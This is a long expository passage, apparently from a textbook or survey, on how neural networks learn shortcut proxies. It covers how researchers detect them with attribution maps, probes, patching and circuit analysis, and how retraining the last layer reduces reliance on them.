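The deep network used a different proxy, the padding around pictures of aeroplanes, which earlier inspection of individual maps had missed. The network accepted only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They found a group of maps that highlighted this padding, and changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

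Clustering works best when a cue produces a similar pattern in many saliency maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) handles cues that change position by averaging the scores within segments of each image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds a statistical test that ranks image blocks by importance and compares three models' rankings over a whole dataset.

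*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) extended attribution to models trained without labels. These models have no class score to explain, so the method divides the similarity between two pictures' embeddings among pairs of features, one from each picture. It showed that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both contained a logo. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer helped to tell types of truck apart, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

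### Proxies spread over the whole picture

All these maps show where a network responds, so they help little when the proxy has no location. Suppose a classifier of the stripe images uses only the sum of the pixel values. Increasing any pixel raises its score by the same amount, so a map of the plain gradient is uniformly grey.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a worse result. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so each pixel's attribution equals its brightness and the map is a copy of the picture. In a vertical image, the 96 stripe pixels receive 1.01 each and the 928 background pixels 0.01 each. The stripe therefore gets 96.96 of the total of 106.24, or 91%, even though the classifier does not use its direction. The attributions are correct by the method's definition, but anyone looking at the map would conclude that the network had learned to recognise stripes.

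One remedy is to calculate attributions for quantities other than pixels. The discrete cosine transform writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from constant brightness to fine ripples. In the standard scaling, the coefficient of the constant pattern in a 32 by 32 picture is the pixel total divided by 32. This coefficient receives the entire attribution of 106.24, and the other 1,023 coefficients receive zero.

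*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) shows the same contrast for frequencies. Its classifier had to detect which of several frequencies a signal contained. The attributions were spread almost evenly over time but peaked sharply at the correct frequencies. The method inserts a transform and its inverse before the network, which leaves the network's answers unchanged but lets the attribution method score frequencies.

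Kauffmann and colleagues used this on a program that looks for manufacturing defects by measuring how much a picture's pixels differ from those of faultless products. The pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, along with some unexplained background. According to the frequency scores, the background contributed mainly through very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which removes such detail, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated system based on a neural network, also got noticeably worse.

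Someone has to choose a transform that suits the proxy. Frequency scores would not clearly show a proxy such as the number of white pixels or the ratio between two areas, because neither corresponds to a few wave patterns.

### Whether maps reveal an unsuspected proxy

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding without suspecting it beforehand, but one success does not show how often the method works. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by planting proxies. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class in each dataset. They also trained networks that did not depend on these cues.

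The table shows how closely the integrated gradients maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the proxy. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated pictures score close to 0. Every input picture contained the proxy.

| Pictures | Network uses the tag | Network does not use the tag | Network uses the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
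| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The maps were much better at highlighting the tag than the blur. But in the knee and dog images, they highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network relied on it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend various dog classifiers on a scale from 1 to 5. They told some participants which proxies to look for. Without this warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the models that used a proxy. The median rating was 3 with each of three types of explanation and 4 without an explanation. With the warning, only one method, which tests how sensitive an answer is to a concept that the user names, brought the median down to 2.

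Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that used a planted proxy and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. On simple pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right 98.7% of the time even when the proxy was noise spread over the whole picture. On flat shapes, it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

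On the three-dimensional shapes, this worked even with pictures from other classes that did not contain the noise. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' figures, in which networks with and without the tag gave only weakly similar maps of clean pictures for three of the four attribution methods. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 networks known to use exactly the proxy in question, so the proxy was unknown only to a person looking at the map. Nobody can train such a classifier for a proxy they have not thought of.

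Later experiments also suggest that the type of proxy matters. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on car pictures with a small white square in one corner. On test pictures without the square, Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions instead of single pixels, peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and a plain gradient map did so 56% of the time. A bright spot in an empty corner could alert someone who didn't already suspect a proxy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a user study in which plain gradient maps were the least useful method for a model that relied on backgrounds but the most useful for one that relied on fine details of leaves.

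Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations should make claims that a test could prove wrong. By this standard, an attribution map suggests hypotheses that still need testing. Adding the tag to an image of a Ferrari and changing the resizing method were two such tests.

### How much reliance is justified

Changing a proxy can show that a network relies on it, but some reliance may be reasonable. A patient's occupation, for example, can carry real information about their health. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, studied a task in which they knew how much reliance was correct.

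In Wu and Xiao's experiment, a language model reads descriptions of two simulated patients and chooses which one should have priority. Each description has 6, 12 or 18 numeric fields. Two thirds of the fields always help determine the patient's true risk. The rest, which they call proxies, differ between two hidden groups, and the researchers decide how much these fields add to the risk, if anything. The model sees either no example patients or 80 of them, with risk scores.

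To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao replace one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have in the other group. They keep everything else fixed and calculate how many percentage points this adds to the probability that the model chooses that patient. They make the same replacements for the true risk rule and for a linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. The difference between model and reference leads to one of three verdicts:

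- Excess, if its 95% interval lies entirely above zero.
- Shortfall, if the interval lies entirely below zero.
- No resolved difference, if the interval includes zero.

When there were twelve fields and 80 examples, and the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The average was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra, so all four models relied on the proxies excessively.

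When the researchers made the proxies more informative, the regression's reliance on them rose to 23 points, but the models barely adjusted. DeepSeek's reliance fell slightly, from 24 to 21 points, which was about right in this setting after being seriously wrong in the earlier one. On average, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen adjusted 5% as much as the regression. A repeated measurement of GPT gave 28%, with a wide margin of error.

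When Sonnet had no examples, renaming informative proxies from biomarkers to neighbourhood and occupation measures also produced shortfalls of 9.6 to 12.1 points relative to the true rule. Part of this may reflect a sensible interpretation of the new names, since a higher "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help.

Reliance also depended on how the proxy's values were labelled. Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with levels and −1.5 with codes, while Qwen's was 26.8 with levels and 10.1 with codes. The difference was smaller for GPT, and DeepSeek's was too uncertain to count. The models apparently treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, whether or not the examples supported this.

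Accuracy did not reveal these errors. In one setting with twelve fields, the four models differed by up to 16.7 points in reliance but by only about two in accuracy.

The comparison favours the regression because it assumes the correct kind of rule from the start. Sonnet was also worse at the task overall, ranking pairs wrongly 27.8 percentage points more often than the regression with twelve fields and 80 examples. Much of the excess may therefore come from failing to learn which fields matter, rather than from a particular tendency to use proxies. Results on real records were mixed. Replacing insurers and admission sources with values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But changing the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, in a version where the insurer was informative, changed them by 40.3 points when the rule justified 10.4.

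### A worked order of tests for a suspected number

Suppose someone suspects that the network for the stripe images uses the pixel total. A sensible order starts with the cheapest tests.

1. Calculate the total for every training picture and look for a threshold that separates the labels. Here 96 does so perfectly. If no threshold beat guessing, the total alone could not be a proxy.
2. Train a linear classifier on the pictures. It cannot represent direction, so a high score on new pictures confirms that the data allow a shortcut.
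3. Change the total. Adding 0.02 to every pixel of a horizontal image raises its total from 85.76 to 106.24. As a control, add 0.02 to a random half of the pixels and subtract it from the other half, which leaves the total unchanged. If only the uniform change alters the answer, the network is sensitive to overall brightness.
4. Separate the total from similar quantities. Raising the 928 background pixels of a horizontal image by 0.02 and lowering the 96 stripe pixels by about 0.19 gives it the background of a vertical image but keeps its total at 85.76. A network that uses the total still answers "horizontal", and one that uses the background answers "vertical".
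5. Raise the total in small steps and note where the answer changes. An exact total rule switches at 96 wherever the stripe is. A switching point that moves with the stripe indicates a related but different rule.
6. Compare accuracy on pictures where total and direction agree and where they disagree, then decide how much reliance is justified. The task is to recognise direction, so the correct reliance on the total is zero.
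7. Calculate attributions for wave patterns instead of pixels. If the constant pattern receives nearly all of the score, this supports the total.

These tests can show that the network behaves as if it used the total. Finding out whether it computes the total internally requires probes and interventions on its activations.

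## Finding the proxy inside the network

A network that behaves as if it used the pixel total might add up every pixel, or it might keep several partial sums that agree with the total on the pictures tested. These two rules can fail on different inputs, so researchers also look for the total in the network's activations.

### Ways of looking inside

The simplest tool is a probe, often a linear regression that predicts a chosen quantity from one layer's activations. Its score, R², is the share of the quantity's variation that it predicts on new examples. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

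A high score from a linear probe can mean very little. The pixel total is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the probe can recover it exactly from the input image before the network processes it.

A probe also requires someone to name the quantity first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations a by way of a much longer list of features f:

f = max(0, E·a + b), copy = D·f + c.

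Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖a − copy‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder represents each activation with only a few of them. It has more features than the layer has dimensions, to allow for superposition. Someone then looks at the examples that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "grass". This can reveal a proxy that nobody suspected, but the name is a guess, because the examples may have something else in common.

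Neither tool shows whether the network uses what it represents. Researchers test this by intervening on the network, using methods such as ablation and patching. In ablation, they remove a component, or replace its activation with an average, and measure how much worse the network performs. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the first run's answer moves towards the second's, the component carries information that affects the answer.

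### A quotient that the output does not read

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) applied probes and patching to the same networks and got conflicting impressions. They trained small transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps separate activations for each position in the text and moves information between positions through a mechanism called attention.

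The task was to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is N/Bᴰ, rounded down, then reduced to its remainder on division by B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are:

1. Bᴰ = 16.
2. N/Bᴰ = 15.94, which rounds down to 15.
3. The remainder of 15 on division by 16 is 15, so the answer is 15.

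Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases absent from their training data. Probes at the position of D recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, compared with only 0.25 and 0.50 for a regression on N, B and D themselves. The networks appeared to compute the formula in stages.

But probes could recover much of this from untrained networks too, sometimes almost as well as from trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and 1. Layers with random weights mix N, B and D in many non-linear ways, and a regression can probably combine those mixtures to approximate the quotient.

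Darade and Thorat then replaced every signal that the output positions received from the position of D with the corresponding signal from a donor run. Each donor input differed from the original in one respect and had a different answer.

| What differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the donor has N = 300 instead of 255, so its rounded quotient is 18 and its answer is 2. If the output used the quotient from this position, patching should change the answer from 15 to 2, but donors of this kind never changed the answer. The output used only D from this position, although the quotient was also present there.

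The timing didn't fit the staged formula either. The probe's score for the quotient was highest after layer 2. Yet when Darade and Thorat blocked the output's access to this position from layer 2 onwards, accuracy was still 91.0%. Blocking layer 1 as well cut it to 35.1%.

A further search suggested that N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes. The networks kept 93.4% accuracy with only about a fifth of the candidate connections. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still calculate something like the formula there.

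### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic without using a single procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's activation with its activation from a different calculation, then identified the set of components that most affected the answer, called a circuit.

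To check the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations. On a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the full model), the circuit scored 0.96. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In that range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. The combined effects of the three neurons would pick out 158, even though no single neuron had calculated it.

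For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. They counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the pattern predicted, so some matches may be loose. They searched for circuits using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuits are better evidence of how it reaches correct answers than of how it makes mistakes.

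These rules are not proxies in the usual sense, because the information they give is correct but incomplete. For example, 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180 under any conditions, but that range doesn't give the exact answer.

### Comparing quantities

A clearer proxy appears when models compare measurements. The bigger number often belongs to the bigger quantity, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on such pairs. They describe each pair by a margin,

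log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r is the number, s is the size of the unit and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m this is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The negative sign means that the second length is greater.

Models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero. This alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model that converted the units with small errors would also fail on close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which cues best predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table gives the R² of linear predictions for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close pairs, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

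| Cues used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Which number is bigger, which unit is bigger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

For close pairs, two crude yes-or-no cues predict the model's preference far better than the actual lengths do. If such a pair has different units, the cues always disagree, since the bigger number must come with the smaller unit. The good fit suggests that the model's preference tends to follow the same cue each time. But part of the fit may come from the preference measure, which averages the log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, so the length of a number could affect the result.

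They also intervened with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which activation directions to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In every layer they report, swapping the differences in number and unit steered the answers more reliably than swapping the two lengths on a common scale. They studied only short answers, and a model that writes out the conversion first may behave differently.

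### Neurons that respond to a skin patch

In vision models, some proxies occupy a definite part of the picture, so single neurons can be scored. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, scored neurons in the layer just before the output. They used Grad-CAM to find the region that most affects a neuron, then calculated the fraction of that region lying on the proxy. The neuron spurious score is the average of this fraction over 50 training pictures. If a neuron's region covers 40 small squares of a picture and 30 of them are on the proxy, the fraction for that picture is 0.75.

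One dataset contains photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training pictures include a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. The hardest test group consists of malignant pictures with a patch pasted in. In another dataset, Waterbirds, the background is the proxy. The table compares ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a transformer for images.

| | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
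|---|---|---|
| Skin: average neuron score | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Skin: worst-group accuracy | 37% | 16% |
| Waterbirds: average neuron score | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | 46% | 65% |

Some ResNet-18 neurons responded almost entirely to the patch in the skin pictures, with scores up to 0.8. Le and colleagues could not find such a clear set in the transformer, whose neurons tended to respond to more scattered areas. They suggest this is because attention combines information from the whole picture.

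But a network with low scores can still rely on the proxy. On skin pictures, the transformer had both the lower scores and the lower worst-group accuracy. Disconnecting ResNet-18's neurons with scores above 0.7 raised its worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Retraining just the output layer on balanced groups instead raised it to 71%, while the average score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. How the network combines its neurons evidently matters more than where each one responds.

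The score also depends on the size of the proxy. A neuron that responded to random areas would score high for a large background and low for a small patch. Calculating the score also requires an outline of the proxy in every picture, so it would not work for a proxy such as the sum of the pixel values, which has no outline.

### Failures predicted from the weights

In very small networks, the weights can show where a learned rule will fail. In one informal experiment, tiny transformers learned to continue strings made of a random block of six letters repeated four times. The weights showed that the models lowered the score of the letter they had just seen. This shortcut is right about 25 times in 26 when the letters are random, but it should make predictions worse on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, which the task allows. The average loss on such strings was 2.31 for both models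 compared, against 1.24 and 1.40 on ordinary strings.

Although the two models had similar losses on ordinary strings, their weights also suggested that they copied letters in different ways. Given two different blocks in a row, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, the two-layer model should go back to the first block and the one-layer model should repeat the second. The measured losses matched this prediction. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 when the first block came next and 6.42 when the second did. The one-layer model had a slightly lower loss for the second block, at 0.73 against 0.99 for the first.

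### One accuracy, several strategies

Those two models had different designs, but networks with the same design and the same kind of data can differ just as much. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained 75 transformers, each with 26 million weights, on documents in which one fact replaces another. In everyday terms, a document might say three times that Anna lives in Rome, then once that she lives in Oslo, and then ask where she lives. The correct answer is the latest value, which in every training document is also the value stated least often.

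All 75 networks were at least 99.9% accurate, so accuracy could not show whether they used recency or rarity. To separate the two, Liao and Liang changed all but the first "Rome" to "Oslo". The document now reads Rome, Oslo, Oslo, Oslo, and the correct answer is still Oslo. A network that uses only recency should be unaffected, whereas one that favours rare values should shift towards Rome. Over 400 documents, they counted how often the edit shifted the network's odds towards Rome.

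They trained three networks, with different random seeds, on each of 25 versions of the data. In 13 of the 25, the share of documents that shifted towards Rome differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The sampling error for any one network was only about 0.025, so a researcher who examined only the first or the last would have been confident in the result, and testing more documents would not have revealed the variation between seeds.

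Some patterns held across seeds. Networks learned to look up the right fact sooner when documents repeated the old value more often. They learned this before step 1,000 with sixteen repetitions, but near step 6,000 with three. The average share also rose with repetition, from 0.479 at three to 0.962 at twelve, before falling to 0.879 at sixteen. In this task, the data determined when a network learned a working strategy much more reliably than which strategy it learned, as one would expect if two rules reduce the loss equally.

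The test records the direction of a shift but not whether the answer changes. A share of 0.977 therefore means the network is sensitive to repetition, but it may still answer "Oslo" every time.

### When the explanation is a shortcut

Like a shortcut, an explanation of a network can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if it matches the network on familiar ones. This is a particular risk when researchers simplify a network before interpreting it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the second layer attends to, keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most.

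With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have expected the original to fail in cases where it succeeded.

Another simplification instead made the network look more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring position. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original network was about 75% accurate, and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

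The strongest directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns require finer detail, which varies less and is lost in the simplification.

The effect also appeared in some tests of models that complete computer code. One model trained on Java had an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, that helped it repeat earlier words. When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear difference between ordinary Java and more deeply nested Java.

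### Circuits that change with the settings

Two researchers can also find different circuits in the same network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits differ, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. They divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1.

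Redrawing the examples at random from the same dataset gave an average overlap of only 0.561. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and reworded prompts (0.799).

Changing the method could matter far more. In one task, the instruction-tuned Llama model had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Two settings of the same search method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits fitted the model about equally well, disagreeing with its answers on 19% and 20% of inputs, so the fit gave no reason to prefer either.

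On another task, two circuits shared one connection out of 14. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained the model's behaviour. Some of the instability may come from circuits that are too small.

Resampling the data can change which circuit a search finds, partly because a connection can matter for one input and hardly at all for the next. Even with exact measurements in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The search then either includes or excludes each connection, which turns small differences in the estimates into different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the circuits overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum.

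Some circuits are more stable than this. In the base-digit task, the circuits of three separately trained networks shared 17 of 18 links. But those links describe the circuits more coarsely, connecting whole positions in the text, and the networks had only one task.

### Parasite features

Interventions can also mislead if the researcher lets a program choose what to swap. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the program can combine two unrelated directions and so produce the effect it was meant to find.

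Their main example starts from a false hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. An ordinary English model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose, to simplify, that two numbers describe its activations. The first, g, is −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, and the model makes no use of it in choosing the verb. The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above zero. It is −1 in both sentences. The construction then goes as follows:

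1. Describe the activations by two new numbers, z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g. This loses nothing, because g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂.
2. For the man, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0. For the woman, z₁ = +1 and z₂ = −2.
3. Copy z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's, leaving z₂ alone. This gives z₁ = +1 and z₂ = 0.
4. Convert back. Now g = +1 and n = +1, so the model continues the man's sentence with "are".

Copying z₁ the other way gives n = −3 and a singular verb. Both results agree with the false hypothesis, but the link between gender and verb comes only from the choice of coordinates. If the second number had been n instead of n − g, copying z₁ would have changed only g, and the verb would have stayed the same.

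The same trick works for many pairs of features. With z₂ = n − kg, a swap changes n by k times the difference in g. k must be large enough that a swap between inputs from different classes moves n across the boundary, but small enough that a swap within a class doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the classes are compact and far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, they proved the same for rotations, the more limited maps that alignment search normally uses.

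They found such features in real models. The gender example worked in Pythia-1B, a small language model. Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B was a more worrying case, because it was plausible that the model had a "carry" feature. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add to more than 9, so a person carries a one. If the model has a feature for this, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a feature, but a slightly more flexible map, which also stretched and skewed two dimensions, found one.

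Several checks suggested that this feature was spurious. In one, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded the model's answers. With a genuine feature, such as the subject's grammatical number, singular inputs already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. In the carry plane, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the answers changed along the other.

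Removing the plane from the activations altogether lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network does not use the plane to add, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A third check was to try to produce an effect that a real carry never has. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten. For the gender example, looking at the model's normal answers is enough.

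The model may still represent a carry feature in a non-linear way that these maps cannot find. Sutter and colleagues also suspect that sparse autoencoders could merge unrelated directions into one feature, but they did not test this.

The underlying dispute goes back to at least 2024, when Makelov and colleagues described a narrower illusion, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output at all. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation that uses such a direction is not necessarily wrong. Sutter and colleagues object that the two directions are causally unrelated, but they give only conditions they consider sufficient for this, not a general definition.

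### Which claims hold up

A parasite can arise only if a program searches for the direction to swap. Darade and Thorat replaced everything that one position sent to the output, and Liao and Liang edited the text, so this objection does not apply to their results. A network can represent a quantity without passing it on, and equally accurate networks can differ in their sensitivity to a proxy, though both findings come from small networks on artificial tasks.

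The evidence on measurements is mixed. The finding that crude cues predict a model's preferences does not rely on intervention, but the causal evidence relies on alignment search. The search had 512 dimensions for each of the two differences, which leaves plenty of room to find directions that change the output when altered but that the network does not normally use. The rival hypotheses had the same total number of dimensions and did worse, which supports the causal evidence, but removing the learned directions would be a stricter test.

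The general claim that arithmetic relies on many partial rules is probably more secure than the list of neurons, since another set of prompts might select different ones. The linear carry feature in Llama-3.1-8B does not explain how the model adds. In the skin pictures, some of ResNet-18's neurons fairly clearly respond mainly to the patch, but they account for little of the network's reliance on it.

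## Changing weights to reduce reliance on a proxy

In Le and colleagues' tests on skin images, retraining only the output layer nearly doubled a network's worst-group accuracy. A network that relies heavily on a proxy can therefore already contain most of what it needs to classify images accurately without it. How many weights must change, and by how much, depends mainly on how well the earlier layers learned the core feature.

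### Retraining the last layer

The best-known version of this repair comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. From examples kept out of training, build a small set in which every combination of label and proxy is equally common. For Waterbirds, this means as many waterbirds on land as on water.
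3. Discard the last layer, keep all the others fixed, and train a new last layer on the balanced set.

The table shows accuracy before and after the repair. In the last dataset, the network must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the proxy is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
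| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the proxy usually gives the right answer. The worst-group results were close to those of the best method that trains the whole network with group labels for every example.

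Kirichenko and colleagues explain the gains by showing that the networks had already learned the core feature. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

These networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. A second experiment avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on pictures whose halves indicated different labels. A new last layer could still classify the lower half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could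 not do so reliably if the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck, unless the training data had included some exceptions to the proxy, and an exception rate of 1% was enough.

The repair changes few weights. With two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 4,096 weights, less than 0.02% of the network. But those weights may have to change a lot. Suppose the earlier layers supply two readings, one for the background and one for the bird, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer computes

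3 × background + 1 × bird.

A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, which is wrong. To correct it, the bird's weight must exceed the background's. The smallest change that makes the two weights equal lowers the background's from 3 to 2 and raises the bird's from 1 to 2. This change has length 1.41, or 45% of the length of the original weight vector, so slight rounding or noise would be too small to do this. The example is simplified, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a score for the background and a score for the bird.

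Later work qualifies the claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to proxies. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the method's success mainly to better group balance in the held-out data. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reusing the original training examples works less well.

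Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on ImageNet networks' reliance on texture rather than shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

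### Which layers contain the shortcut

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They used three proxies: a faint handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in celebrity faces. Each proxy matched the label in nearly every picture in the skewed data but gave no information about the label in the clean data.

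They divided each network into six blocks of layers and built hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. Two quantities describe what a set of blocks contributes, with all errors measured on clean test pictures:

- **Spurious feature encoding** is the error of the fully skewed network minus the error of a hybrid in which these blocks come from the clean network and the rest train on skewed data. It is large if the shortcut depends on these blocks having learned the proxy.
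- **Core feature forgetting** is the error of a hybrid in which these blocks come from the skewed network and the rest train on clean data, minus the error of the fully clean network. It is large if these blocks have lost information that the rest cannot recover.

For example, a ResNet-18 had an error of 4.3% after clean training on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% after skewed training, a gap of 21 percentage points. The table shows how much of this gap each block adds when combined with all the blocks before it.

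| Block | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.1% | 76.1% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the proxy and later layers mostly forget the core feature. This order is clearer than the exact layers where each process happens. In these networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, the first layer contributed little to either process. For gender in faces, most of the encoding happened in the fifth block.

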